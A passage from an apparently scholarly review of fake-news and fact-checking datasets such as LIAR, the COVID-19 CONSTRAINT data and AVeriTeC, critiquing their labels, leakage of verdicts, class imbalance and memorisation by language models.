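Even the usual two-way split, which separates "barely true" from "half true", is open to dispute. PolitiFact uses "barely true" for statements that contain some truth but ignore critical facts, and "half true" for statements that are at least partly accurate but leave out important details. Whether a missing fact is critical or merely important is a matter of judgement, and 4,746 statements, or 37% of LIAR, have one of these two ratings. If another careful fact-checker moved a fifth of them across the line, more than 7% of the two-way labels would change. That is larger than most of the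 differences between the models that researchers have compared on LIAR.

The finer ratings are also useful for training. Pelrine and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa-large on the six ratings and then tested it on the two-class task. It was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 63.5% when they trained it on two classes. On newer PolitiFact statements, accuracy rose more, from 69.4% to 75.8%.

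Researchers can also lose statements by accident. Pelrine and colleagues found only 1,267 test statements instead of 1,283, and traced this to a loading error that had joined several statements together. Their full dataset had 12,791 statements, 45 too few. *Experiments with truth* and *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (Khan, Khondaker and colleagues, 2021) use the same number, so the error has probably affected several papers. It is too small to matter much, but counting the statements would have revealed it.

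### LIAR-PLUS, LIAR-New and LIAR2

Three later datasets extend LIAR or follow its design. LIAR-PLUS, by Alhindi, Petridis and Muresan, keeps the statements and ratings and adds text from PolitiFact's justification for each verdict. Its class proportions are therefore essentially LIAR's. The other two differ much more:

| Rating | LIAR | LIAR-New | LIAR2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pants on fire | 1,050 | 359 | 3,031 |
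| False | 2,511 | 1,067 | 6,605 |
| Barely true or mostly false | 2,108 | 237 | 3,603 |
| Half true | 2,638 | 147 | 3,709 |
| Mostly true | 2,466 | 99 | 3,429 |
| True | 2,063 | 48 | 2,585 |
| Total | 12,836 | 1,957 | 22,962 |
| False after the usual cut | 44% | 85% | 58% |

Justifications make the task more realistic in one way, because a fact-checker needs evidence, but PolitiFact wrote them after reaching its verdict, so they can reveal it. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) reports that the evidence in another set of PolitiFact claims sometimes contains the rating or its definition. Deleting the verdict doesn't solve this. When Pelrine and colleagues gave GPT-4 the PolitiFact articles about the statements in LIAR-New, its macro-F1 was 98.6. Without the final verdict it was still 90.7, compared with 60.5 to 68.8 for an earlier version of the model given only the statements. A high score on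 LIAR-PLUS may therefore show that a model can follow a fact-checker's argument, but it isn't evidence that the model could check a new claim.

Pelrine and colleagues built LIAR-New from fact-checks that PolitiFact published between about the end of September 2021 and mid-November 2022. They wanted statements that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen in training, since most of its training data ended in September 2021. They translated every statement into French by hand. They also labelled 927 statements as possible to judge from the text, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible.

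Those labels are a useful test of what a model has learned. When GPT-4 had to answer true or false, its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the possible statements to 71.0% on the impossible ones, as one would expect. RoBERTa-large, trained on LIAR's six ratings, did better on the impossible statements (83.6%) than on the possible ones (79.4%). Pelrine and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa-large used patterns in PolitiFact's data that would not carry over to other material.

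The large share of false statements in LIAR-New inflates accuracy. GPT-4 was right 81.2% of the time, but a program that always answered "false" would have been right about 85% of the time. Macro-F1 is more informative here, since GPT-4 scores 68.8 and always answering "false" scores about 46. The large share of false statements also inflates precision. A detector that catches 65% of false statements and wrongly flags 35% of the others would have a precision of 59% on LIAR and 91% on LIAR-New.

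*LIAR2* (Xu and Kechadi, 2024) is a larger set of PolitiFact statements that adds dates, speaker descriptions and justifications. If it includes nearly all of LIAR, about 75% of the statements it adds are on the false side of the usual cut. PolitiFact's selection therefore seems to have shifted towards false claims after 2016, perhaps because it checked more viral posts. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that Wang sampled LIAR to make its classes more even, which could also explain part of the difference.

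Papers With Code 2's *LIAR2* page lists a model's accuracy at predicting the six ratings from different inputs. Always answering "false" would be right about 29% of the time.

| Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Statement | 32.0% |
| Subject | 32.7% |
| Speaker's name | 33.1% |
| Speaker's credibility history | 50.6% |
| Justification | 61.2% |
| Everything | 70.2% |
| Everything except the statement | 71.8% |

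The text of a claim was no more useful to this model than its subject or the speaker's name, and the model did slightly better without the text. Most of its success came from the justification and the credibility history. The page doesn't specify whether the history excludes the current statement, so the 50.6% might reflect real differences between speakers, leakage of the current statement's label, or both. Anyone who reports a score of about 70% on LIAR2 should say which fields the model used, because classifying a claim from the statement alone is a different task.

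### Scores since 2017

Better language models have improved text-only scores less than one might expect. Whitehouse found that BERT and similar models were right 26% to 29% of the time on LIAR's six ratings, even with a database of facts. The same models scored 97% to 98% on a set of COVID-19 posts. Khan and colleagues found a similar contrast with two-way labels. BERT and RoBERTa reached 62% on LIAR, where always answering "true" would score about 56%, but they reached 95% to 98% on two collections of news articles.

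Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate each statement from 0 to 100. Counting ratings above 50 as true gave an accuracy of 64.9%. Raising the threshold to 71, the best value on the validation set, increased accuracy to 68.2%. GPT-4 therefore tended to rate statements as more truthful than PolitiFact did, or at least more truthful than the usual division of PolitiFact's labels into true and false implies. The best of their smaller models, ConvBERT, reached 66.7%. With 1,267 test statements, the sampling error on each score is about 2.6 points either way, so GPT-4's 1.5-point lead isn't clear evidence that it is more accurate.

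The version of the model mattered more. When the prompt asked for a plain true or false, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 66.5% and the June version scored 56.0%, about the same as always answering "true". Two researchers who each tested a different version could have reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-4 was good at this task.

Many of LIAR's statements don't contain enough information to be rated. GPT-4 gave no usable rating for 69 of the test statements, and one of the researchers read all 69 and agreed that none could be judged from the text alone. One was "I said no to these big bank bailouts", which can't be checked without knowing who said it and which bailouts they meant. When Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4 mark statements as uncertain, it marked 914 test statements, or 72%, and rated about 82% of the rest correctly.

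Thibault and colleagues later tested a January 2024 version of GPT-4 with and without web search. These are its F1 scores:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---:|---:|
| LIAR | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| LIAR-New | 63.6% | 69.7% |

These scores are not comparable with Pelrine and colleagues' figures, probably because Thibault and colleagues grouped the ratings differently. Search surprisingly made the model worse on LIAR, plausibly because the statements are old and undated. A claim about the number of jobs created "since the beginning of the year" may have been true in 2011, but a search could return figures for any year. The model is now well behind the leading ones, so its scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do with either dataset.

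### LIAR in 2026

Researchers still use LIAR to compare methods. Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*, tested models on seven datasets. They turned each text into a list of word weights and linked it to the two or five most similar texts. A graph neural network then classified each text using its words and those of the linked texts. The best network's F1 score was 59.2% on LIAR, compared with 69.5% to 96.8% on the other six datasets.

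Kuntur and colleagues describe LIAR as a six-class task, but their results look like those from a two-class task. Their network's F1 of 59.2% would be about double what other text-only models have achieved on the six ratings. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.19, which fits an accuracy of about 60% with two fairly even classes. With six classes, the same accuracy would give a coefficient above 0.5. If they did use two classes, their network did no better than the BERT models Khan and colleagues had tested five years earlier.

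Their comparison with simpler models is also doubtful. Logistic regression averaged an F1 of 49.4% on LIAR with a standard deviation of 20.7 points, which suggests that some runs failed badly. On ISOT it averaged 67.9%, while Verma's logistic regression scored above 98%. The network's lead over logistic regression on LIAR may therefore come mostly from a weak baseline.

LIAR remains a good source of real political claims with carefully researched verdicts. It is best suited to testing systems that look up evidence, as long as they are also given the speaker and context. Researchers should add dates, remove items that make no claim, such as "On redistricting", and keep PolitiFact's own article and copies of it out of the search results. The six ratings are useful for studying partly true claims, which datasets with only two labels leave out.

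LIAR is less suitable as training data. When Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on it, the model's two-way accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.2%. They suspect that learning to give confident answers about statements that are impossible to assess caused part of the drop, though they tried only one set-up.

A modern language model tested on LIAR may have memorized the verdicts, which have been online for years. LIAR-New avoided this problem for GPT-4 in 2023, but it offers little protection when testing models trained on data from after 2022. A fairer test would use statements that PolitiFact checked after the model's training data ended. If a model that reads only the statements scores far above 70% on the original two-way task, its developers should first check whether it can reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts from memory.

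## The COVID-19 fake-news datasets

Text-only models do badly on LIAR, whose true and false statements come from the same site and read alike. Such models do far better on the COVID-19 dataset that Patwa, Sharma and colleagues (2020) released in *Fighting an Infodemic*. It has 10,700 English posts and articles, 5,600 (52.34%) labelled real and 5,100 (47.66%) labelled fake. *Constraint 2021* (2021) gives "If you take Crocin thrice a day you are safe" as an example of a fake item and "Wearing mask can protect you from the virus" as an example of a real one. Few pairs in the dataset are as alike as this one, because the real and fake items come from different sources.

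### Official announcements and everything else

Patwa and colleagues took the real items from tweets by 14 official or verified sources, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Indian Council of Medical Research. Someone read each tweet and marked it real if it contained useful information about COVID-19, such as case numbers, vaccine progress or government policy. The reader judged usefulness, so the main evidence that a tweet is true is that a trusted account posted it, which in practice makes the label close to a publisher-level one.

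The fake items came from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Boomlive, and from posts, articles and public statements that had turned out to be false. The two classes look quite different:

| | Real | Fake |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average length in words | 31.97 | 21.65 |
| Average length in characters | 218 | 143 |
| Distinct words | 22,916 | 19,728 |
| Frequent words found mainly in this class | cases, tests, total, confirmed | trump, says, video, vaccine |

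Only 5,141 of the dataset's roughly 37,500 distinct words occur in both classes. Many of the others are probably names, numbers and hashtags that occur once or twice. Patwa and colleagues point out that many important words occur in both classes, which is true of "people" and "new". But a tweet containing "cases", "tests" and "confirmed" is very likely to be a health agency's daily count, so a model can do well by separating institutional announcements from everything else.

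Fact-checkers' own wording can also reveal the label. One item labelled fake, "Scene from TV series viral as dead doctors in Italy due to COVID-19", is an accurate description of a false post. "Says" and "video" may be common in the fake class partly because fact-checkers use these words to describe what they are checking. The fake class also includes a tweet correcting a quotation falsely attributed to the Nobel laureate Tasuku Honjo, and the Lancet's notice retracting a study of hydroxychloroquine. A model trained on such items could learn to treat corrections as fake.

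Most of what people posted about the pandemic is missing. Neither collection method would normally pick up a nurse describing her shift, a parent asking whether the school was open, a complaint about the lockdown, or an ordinary user's accurate summary of the rules. Mistakes by the authorities would also be hard to identify from the labels, since a false but useful-looking tweet from one of the 14 sources would probably have been labelled "real".

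### The CONSTRAINT 2021 shared task

Patwa and colleagues' best model was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two classes. It reached an F1 of 93.32% on the test set using only weighted word counts, with no access to outside information. Logistic regression scored 91.96%, and all the experiments took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

The CONSTRAINT 2021 workshop then used the dataset for a shared task in which 166 teams trained on the same posts and competed on the same 2,140 test items. *g2tmn at Constraint@AAAI2021* (Glazkova, Glazkov and Trifonov, 2020) describes the winning entry, which combined BERT models already adapted to COVID-19 tweets and reached an F1, weighted by class size, of 98.69%. *Model Generalization on COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (Bang, Ishii and colleagues, 2021) reports 98.13%, and *A transformer based approach for fighting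 COVID-19 fake news* (Shifath, Khan and Islam, 2021) reports 97.99%, which placed 20th. These scores correspond to about 28, 40 and 43 mistakes, so the first and twentieth entries differed by only about 15 posts.

### From 98% to 38%

Bang and colleagues also tested their models on tweets from another dataset. They took 260 of Alam and colleagues' English tweets, which they call Tweets-19, and set aside 60 for validation. Of the other 200, 172 were real and 28 fake. These are the weighted F1 scores, with a program that always answers "real" added for comparison:

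| Model | Training posts | CONSTRAINT test set | Tweets-19 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa-large | 6,420 | 98.13% | 33.65% |
| BERT-large, noise-resistant training | 6,420 | 96.91% | 38.18% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64, chosen for influence | 87.69% | 54.33% |
| RoBERTa-large | 64, chosen at random | 89.09% | 45.45% |
| RoBERTa-large | None | 34.36% | 46.24% |
| Always "real" | None | 36.0% | 79.5% |

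The model that scored 98.13% on the shared task scored 33.65% on Tweets-19. The best score there without data cleansing, 38.18%, belongs to a different model, trained with a method meant to cope with wrong labels. Both did worse than RoBERTa-large with no training on the task at all. (These two scores seem to cover all 260 tweets, because the accuracy reported with the first, 33.85%, is 88 out of 260 and can't come from 200.)

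For the cleansing, Bang and colleagues estimated how much each training post helped the model on the validation posts:

influence = loss without the training post − loss with it

A post has a positive influence if training on it lowers the model's loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. Retraining the model thousands of times to measure this would take too long, so the researchers used each post to train only its own random half of the connections in the model's last layer. The other half stood in for a model that had never seen that post. They then discarded the posts with the lowest influence and trained the model again. Discarding 99% of the posts worked best for Tweets-19.

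The rise to 54.33% is less impressive than it looks. The validation posts included the 60 labelled tweets from Tweets-19, so the model had some help from the test dataset. Training on 64 random posts gave more than half of the improvement, which suggests that much of it came from learning less about the CONSTRAINT data. The cleansed model still wrongly flagged about 42% of the real tweets, did much worse than always answering "real", and lost more than ten points on the original task. However, a model that can score 89% on that task after seeing 64 random posts must be relying on very easy cues.

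### How much the label definitions explain

The two datasets define their labels differently. In Tweets-19, a tweet is labelled "fake" if an annotator thought it contained false information, without fact-checking it. Some false tweets were therefore probably labelled real, and a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as wrong.

This can't explain most of the gap. Over five runs, RoBERTa-large caught 99% of the fake tweets but also flagged about 80% of the real ones (roughly 137 of 172). For those flags to be correct, most of the tweets annotators had accepted would have to be false. The different meaning of "real" explains the gap much better. In the CONSTRAINT data, a real item is an official announcement, and hardly any ordinary tweet looks like one. CoAID's model had the same trouble with comments from before the pandemic.

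The lower proportion of fake tweets accounts for perhaps a quarter of the fall in weighted F1. With the same error rates on a test set that was 47.66% fake, the score would be about 50%. The test is so small that a single fake tweet changes recall by 3.6 points, but sampling error could not make a good detector flag nearly everything.

### Four other designs

Other COVID-19 datasets differ from this one, and from each other, in content and labelling. CoAID (Cui and Lee, 2020) contains health news, claims and posts. FakeCovid (Shahi and Nandini) contains articles from fact-checkers. ReCOVery (2020) contains news articles labelled according to their publisher, and CMU-MisCov19 (Memon and Carley) contains hand-labelled tweets.

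| Dataset | Source | Unit | Labels | Size and proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patwa and colleagues | Official accounts and fact-checking sites | Mostly short posts | Real, fake | 10,700 items, 48% fake |
| CoAID | Nine health sites, WHO and fact-checking sites | Articles, claims, platform posts, tweets | True, fake | 3,769 articles, 5% fake; 692 platform posts, 94% fake |
| FakeCovid | 92 fact-checking sites | Fact-checked articles | Fact-checkers' verdicts | 7,501 fake and 122 real in one conversion |
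| ReCOVery | 60 publishers of very high or very low credibility | Articles and tweets about them | Reliable, unreliable | 2,029 articles, 140,820 tweets |
| CMU-MisCov19 | Twitter | Tweets | 17 categories | 4,573 tweets |

None of these proportions estimates how common misinformation was. Fake articles make up a small share of CoAID's articles because Cui and Lee downloaded thousands of articles from reliable health sites. Its platform posts are nearly all fake because fact-checkers seldom write about true ones. A model trained on both together can predict the label just from whether the text is a post or an article.

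The off-topic "real news" in CoAID includes headlines as well as tweets. *Panacea Dataset LARGE*, a merged list of claims from several collections, includes a CoAID headline about children's screen time labelled "True". Another "true" headline, "Could We Be Stuck With Physical Distancing Until 2022?", is a question.

Cui and Lee's best detector on CoAID, which also took users' comments as input, had an F1 of only 0.58 on an early version in which 8% of the articles were fake. Its precision was 0.90 and its recall 0.48, so its main fault was missing fake articles, although Cui and Lee attribute the poor results to false alarms caused by the class imbalance. They also warn that fake items would be even rarer in practice.

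Shifath and colleagues reduced FakeCovid's verdicts to two labels, which left about 98% of it labelled fake, and added it to their CONSTRAINT training data. This raised the fake share of the training set from 48% to 75%, and all their models did worse on the validation set. They suspect the class imbalance, but the text could also be the cause, because the added examples were article titles rather than tweets.

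In ReCOVery, each article inherits its publisher's rating and each tweet inherits the article's, which mislabels tweets that criticise an unreliable article. *MMCoVaR* (Chen, Chu and Subbalakshmi, 2021), which introduces a dataset on vaccines, tries to detect whether a tweet agrees with the article it links to by comparing their wording and readability. This test is weak because someone can repeat a headline to mock it, and it left 71% of the 24,184 tweets "inconclusive". The Daily Mail also supplied 48% of the dataset's unreliable articles, so a model could learn to recognise that one newspaper.

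CMU-MisCov19 most closely resembles what a detector would process on Twitter. Its categories include conspiracy theories and fake cures, but also satire, corrections, panic buying, irrelevant tweets and tweets too ambiguous to classify. Researchers can therefore test whether a detector mistakes satire or corrections for misinformation.

### Fifteen models on five datasets

*Testing the Generalization of Neural Language Models for COVID-19 Misinformation Detection* (Wahle, Ashok and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2021) compared 15 language models on five datasets. Two of these, COVID19FN and COVID-CQ, are not in the table above. COVID19FN is a set of news items, and COVID-CQ labels tweets as for, against or neutral about a drug treatment.

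| Dataset | Classes | Macro-F1 of BERT | Best macro-F1 | Best model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| CoAID (articles) | 2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | BART |
| ReCOVery (articles) | 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 | COVID-RoBERTa |
| COVID19FN | 2 | 0.65 | 0.83 | BART |
| COVID-CQ | 3 | 0.76 | 0.78 | COVID-RoBERTa |
| CMU-MisCov19 | 17 | 0.54 | 0.58 | CT-BERT |

Training a model on COVID-19 text before teaching it to detect misinformation didn't help in general. Extra training on scientific papers raised RoBERTa's score on ReCOVery from 0.81 to 0.91 but lowered it on CMU-MisCov19 from 0.53 to 0.40. CT-BERT, the kind of model that won the CONSTRAINT task, was the best of the 15 models on CMU-MisCov19 and the worst on COVID19FN. This is good evidence against choosing a model by its score on a single dataset.

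Wahle and colleagues trained each model separately on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, so their study doesn't test generalisation the way Bang and colleagues did. The 0.96 on CoAID shows only that BART can learn CoAID's labels.

### When the official answer changes

On 28 March 2020, WHO posted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" on Twitter, saying the virus spread mainly through droplets too heavy to hang in the air. Some reports already suggested otherwise, according to *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline of WHO's statements. In July, 239 scientists asked WHO to reconsider. WHO still held that most infection came from close contact. But Benedetta Allegranzi, its technical lead for infection prevention, said airborne spread could not be ruled out in crowded, closed and poorly ventilated places, according to WHYY's *WHO: Aerosolized particles unlikely to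 be significant source of COVID-19 transmission*. On 9 July, WHO published a new scientific brief that acknowledged the possibility for the first time.

The Lysol claim described earlier became true because someone tested the product. In contrast, the virus spread the same way in March and July, but the official assessment of how it spread changed. Dataset labels taken from WHO could therefore have been wrong from the start.

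"COVID-19 is airborne" was the second most common claim that Cui and Lee found on Twitter. They don't give its label, but they took their claims from WHO and the website Medical News Today, so it was probably "fake". Under Patwa and colleagues' rule, WHO's tweet would have qualified as "real". The merged Panacea list labels the May 2020 headline "Tackling airborne transmission of COVID-19 indoors" as "True". A model trained on all three sources could receive contradictory information about the same fact.

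A dated label would keep both assessments:

| Claim | Date | Verdict | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 is airborne | 28 March 2020 | False | WHO |
| COVID-19 is airborne | 9 July 2020 | Unresolved | WHO |

A researcher could use these dates to test whether a detector follows official advice, by comparing its labels with what WHO was saying when each post appeared, or whether it is right, by comparing them with the best evidence available now. Recording the authority also allows a second row for the same date, giving the view of scientists who disagreed. WHO does something similar on its website, where *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), a brief dated 29 March, has a notice that a new version followed on 9 July.

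### Tweets that disappear

Because of Twitter's terms, CoAID's public release contains only the ID numbers of its tweets. Chen and colleagues also released their tweets as IDs. Anyone who wants the text has to download it with a program such as Hydrator, which can't retrieve deleted or private tweets, or tweets from suspended accounts.

The tweets that disappear from these datasets are unlikely to be a random sample, because platforms removed some COVID-19 misinformation and people sometimes delete posts that turn out to be wrong. CoAID originally had 10,923 tweets about fake items and 149,744 about true ones, so the fake class made up 6.8% of the total. If 40% of the tweets about fake items and 10% of those about true items had disappeared, the fake share would be 4.6%. The remaining tweets about fake items would also be the ones that moderators had missed or judged harmless. Two teams that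 downloaded the dataset a year apart would have different data, so their scores would not be strictly comparable.

Patwa and colleagues' dataset avoids this problem because the released files contain the text of each post. That makes it much easier to reuse, which may be one reason it has lasted.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

Patel, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Detection using Large Language Models with Explainability*, report that DistilBERT was 97.7% accurate on "COVID Fake News", which they call a real-world benchmark. It is not clear which dataset this was. They cite Patwa and colleagues in one place and FakeCovid in another, and their count of 10,201 items matches neither. They also found that "hoax" and "vaccine" were among the words that most influenced the model, while "study" and "safe" made it less likely to label a text fake. They take this as support for the model's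 reliability, but one would expect the same from a model that had learned the vocabulary of two kinds of source.

ReCOVery is also still in use. *Is Less Really More?* (2025) describes ReCOVery's labels as "real" and "fake", although they are ratings of publishers. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), on a fact-checking competition, cites the overview of the CONSTRAINT task, but that doesn't mean anyone in the competition tested a system on the CONSTRAINT data.

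The conditions of 2020 excuse many of these datasets' flaws. Researchers needed data within weeks, the science was unsettled, and relying on health agencies was a sensible way to get labels quickly. *ReCOVery* openly describes its labels as a compromise between size and accuracy. Haste is a weaker excuse for leaving out ordinary posts, since *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) compared misinformation with a background collection of COVID-19 tweets. It does not excuse a paper written in 2025, four years after Bang and colleagues showed how badly a model that scores 98% on this benchmark can do on other tweets about the same disease.

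## How new events, missing evidence and language models separate tests from use

Even a dataset with accurate labels, varied topics and a realistic share of false posts could be easier than real use, because its claims are old. Somebody has usually investigated a claim by the time it enters a dataset, and the result may be in a language model's training data. A deployed detector has to classify many claims within hours of their appearance, when there may be no verdict to look up and none in the training data.

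### Claims that nothing contradicts yet

One false claim during the pandemic was that half a million sharks could be killed to make COVID-19 vaccines. No reliable source had said that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because nobody had a reason to. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by tracing it to the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that most misinformation is like this. They read the fact-checks of 100 false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, and set aside 25 that involved such things as manipulated images or scam websites. This is how the fact-checkers refuted the other 75:

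| Main method | Claims |
|---|---:|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim itself | 20 |
| Evidence against the reasoning behind the claim | 35 |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

A program that only looks for text contradicting a claim could therefore refute about 27% of the 75 claims. For 49 of them, it would also need information about what the claim was based on. The sample is small and the categories overlap, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. A current language model with web search can try to trace a claim to its origin, so 27% is not an upper limit for today's systems. But tracing a claim is much easier with the original post, and many datasets keep only a sentence from it.

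### Refutations written after the claim

Many datasets include evidence that did not exist when the claim appeared, which hides this difficulty. MultiFC pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with Google search results. Glockner and colleagues searched those results for links to fact-checks and phrases that reveal a verdict, and found such leaks for 69.7% of the misinformation claims. Hand checks suggest that the true share is about 77%, because 97 of 100 flagged claims and 32 of 100 unflagged ones had a leak.

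Blocking fact-checking sites would not remove all of these leaks. One leak, for a claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group, came from a Pinterest page that mentioned "fake news reports".

Glockner and colleagues then trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the search results, with and without the claim:

| Input | Correct, leaked evidence | Correct, no leak found |
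|---|---:|---:|
| Search results only | 59.2% | 23.0% |
| Search results and claim | 59.3% | 25.9% |

With leaked evidence, the model did just as well without being given the claim. Leaked evidence also helped when the researchers compared results on the same claims, so a different mix of ratings doesn't fully explain the gap between the columns. The gap was smaller on Snopes claims, at 11.5 points when the model was given both the claim and the evidence.

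### AVeriTeC's defences

Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, tried to prevent such leaks in a dataset of 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Their annotators worked in stages:

1. One annotator took a claim from a fact-checking article and added missing context, such as the country it concerned.
2. Another broke the fact-checker's reasoning into questions and answered them from web pages. The search tool was meant to return only pages older than the claim, and the fact-check itself did not count as evidence.
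3. A third, who had not seen the fact-check, gave a verdict from the questions and answers alone.
4. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the second and third stages. The researchers dropped the claim if the verdicts still differed.

The third stage tests whether the evidence is sufficient, which few earlier datasets did. The date limit is less reliable, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues call their guarantee of it approximate. Google sometimes gets a page's date wrong, and when annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the fact-check's date, which can be days later. About 6% of the answers in the development set came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the same claim earlier.

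Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, measured what remained after removing fact-checking sites. They found a reliable publication date for 2,232 of 5,565 answers, and 18.8% of those were newer than the claim. They then gave the language model Qwen3-14B either all the evidence or only the evidence they could date to before the claim:

| Claims | Earlier evidence only | All evidence |
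|---|---:|---:|
| No datable earlier evidence (1,361) | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some datable earlier evidence (1,152) | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All (2,513) | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Hindsight explains only part of the overall gain of 6.3 points. In the first row, the model had nothing to read in one condition, often because the researchers couldn't date the pages. The 3.1-point gain in the second row is a better estimate of the effect of hindsight, and Lu and Setiawan treat even that as an upper bound. AVeriTeC's leak is therefore real but much less serious than MultiFC's.

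### Three years of AVeriTeC contests

AVeriTeC's makers also run contests, in which a verdict counts only if the system's evidence is close enough to the annotators'. The results are in Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, and Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*:

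| Year | Test claims | Models allowed | Best score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2024 | 1,215 text claims | Any | 63% |
| 2025 | 1,000 text claims from 2024 | Open models on one graphics processor, one minute per claim | 33.2% |
| 2026 | 352 claims with images | Any | 54.5% |

In 2025 the organisers restricted the models and changed both the claims and the method of scoring evidence, so the fall in scores that year doesn't mean that fact-checking systems got worse. In 2026 they changed the task itself.

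The 2026 scores are also rather imprecise. A language model judged how well each system's evidence covered the evidence annotators had collected, and its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.31, compared with 0.50 between human raters. The top two teams differed by 0.9 points, or about three claims.

The contests still give systems an advantage they would not have in real use. For each claim, the organisers provide a collection of web pages that includes the annotators' own sources and other pages found with search queries based partly on the annotators' questions and answers. A system checking a new claim has to work out what to search for, and good evidence may not exist.

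This makes the results on claims labelled "not enough evidence" particularly important. The 2026 test set had about 21 of these, and the winning system got none of them right. The best of the six teams scored 14%, below the organisers' simple baseline of 19%. The exact scores are unreliable with so few claims, but none of the systems was good at identifying claims that lacked enough evidence.

### Testing for memory

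A language model may have memorised the verdicts in any published dataset, not just LIAR. Researchers usually test for this by comparing how well the model does on claims from before and after the date its training data end. If it does much worse on the later claims, memory probably helped with the earlier ones.

Such tests have given contradictory results, even for the same model. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.1% before its cut-off to 48.7% after it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports that it rose from 72.6% to 80.5%, and points out that a claim made after the cut-off can be about an earlier event.

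The mix of labels can also change over time. By 2021, less than 10% of the claims PolitiFact checked were true or mostly true, according to Glockner and colleagues. A model that tends to answer "false" would seem to improve on these newer claims even if it knew nothing about them.

Even a test on matched material can mislead. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that a drop in scores on a programming benchmark after the cut-off disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems. A drop is therefore some evidence of memorisation, but the lack of one doesn't rule it out.

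Lu and Setiawan tested memory differently, by replacing names, places and dates in 2,554 AVeriTeC claims with placeholders. When Qwen3-14B was given no evidence, the replacements reduced its accuracy only from 71.0% to 67.8%, but the share of true claims it labelled as true fell from 42% to 13%. For example, it labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as true with complete confidence, then labelled the same sentence without the names and date as false with equal confidence.

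Masking also removes information that any fact-checker would need. To allow for this, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training data end in 2017, and it recognised more true claims after masking than before. This supports their view that Qwen relied on memory, but GPT-2-XL is a weak comparison because it classified only 61% of the original claims correctly, and always answering "false" would have scored 68%.

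### New claims that old knowledge can settle

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*, asked whether using only recent claims solves the problem. They collected 901 English claims from October to December 2025, after the August 2025 cut-off of GPT-5.2. They asked each of six models to write a fact-check of every claim from memory, and another model then extracted the separate pieces of evidence from it and from the real fact-check. After pairing the most similar pieces, they calculated

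memory score = total similarity of the pairs / number of pieces in the real fact-check

They flagged a claim as potentially answerable from memory if it exceeded a threshold on three different measures of similarity. They also tested each model as a fact-checker with web search:

| Model | Claims flagged | Macro-F1, flagged | Macro-F1, others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 57.7 | 52.8 |
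| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.1% | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 54.8 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 22.9% | 61.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 56.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 29.3% | 57.5 | 47.2 |

One flagged claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. The claim was new, but a model could reject it because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30. Another was that a town in England had cancelled its New Year's fireworks because of a walrus. This did happen, in 2022.

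All six models did better on the flagged claims, though the differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the others. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

He and colleagues call the flagged claims contaminated, which is a little harsh. Knowing the minimum age for senators isn't cheating, and a deployed system could use the same knowledge. People also often repeat old rumours, so removing every flagged claim would make a benchmark harder than real use. It seems better to keep these claims and report their scores separately. The flags are also imperfect. On a sample of 180 claims, the two measures based on meaning agreed with human judgements 76% and 82% of the time, with thresholds chosen on that same sample.

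### How web search brings the leak back

Testing a model on claims made after its training cut-off prevents it from remembering the verdict, but a model with web search can still find it. Researchers normally test models weeks or months after the claims appeared, when fact-checks and news reports are already online. Singh and colleagues found that Grok 4.3 had a macro-F1 of 54 on recent claims when answering directly, 72 when it reasoned first and 84 with web search. The claims date from 2025 and the researchers built the dataset in 2026, so some of the gain from web search could come from pages that did not exist when the claims appeared.

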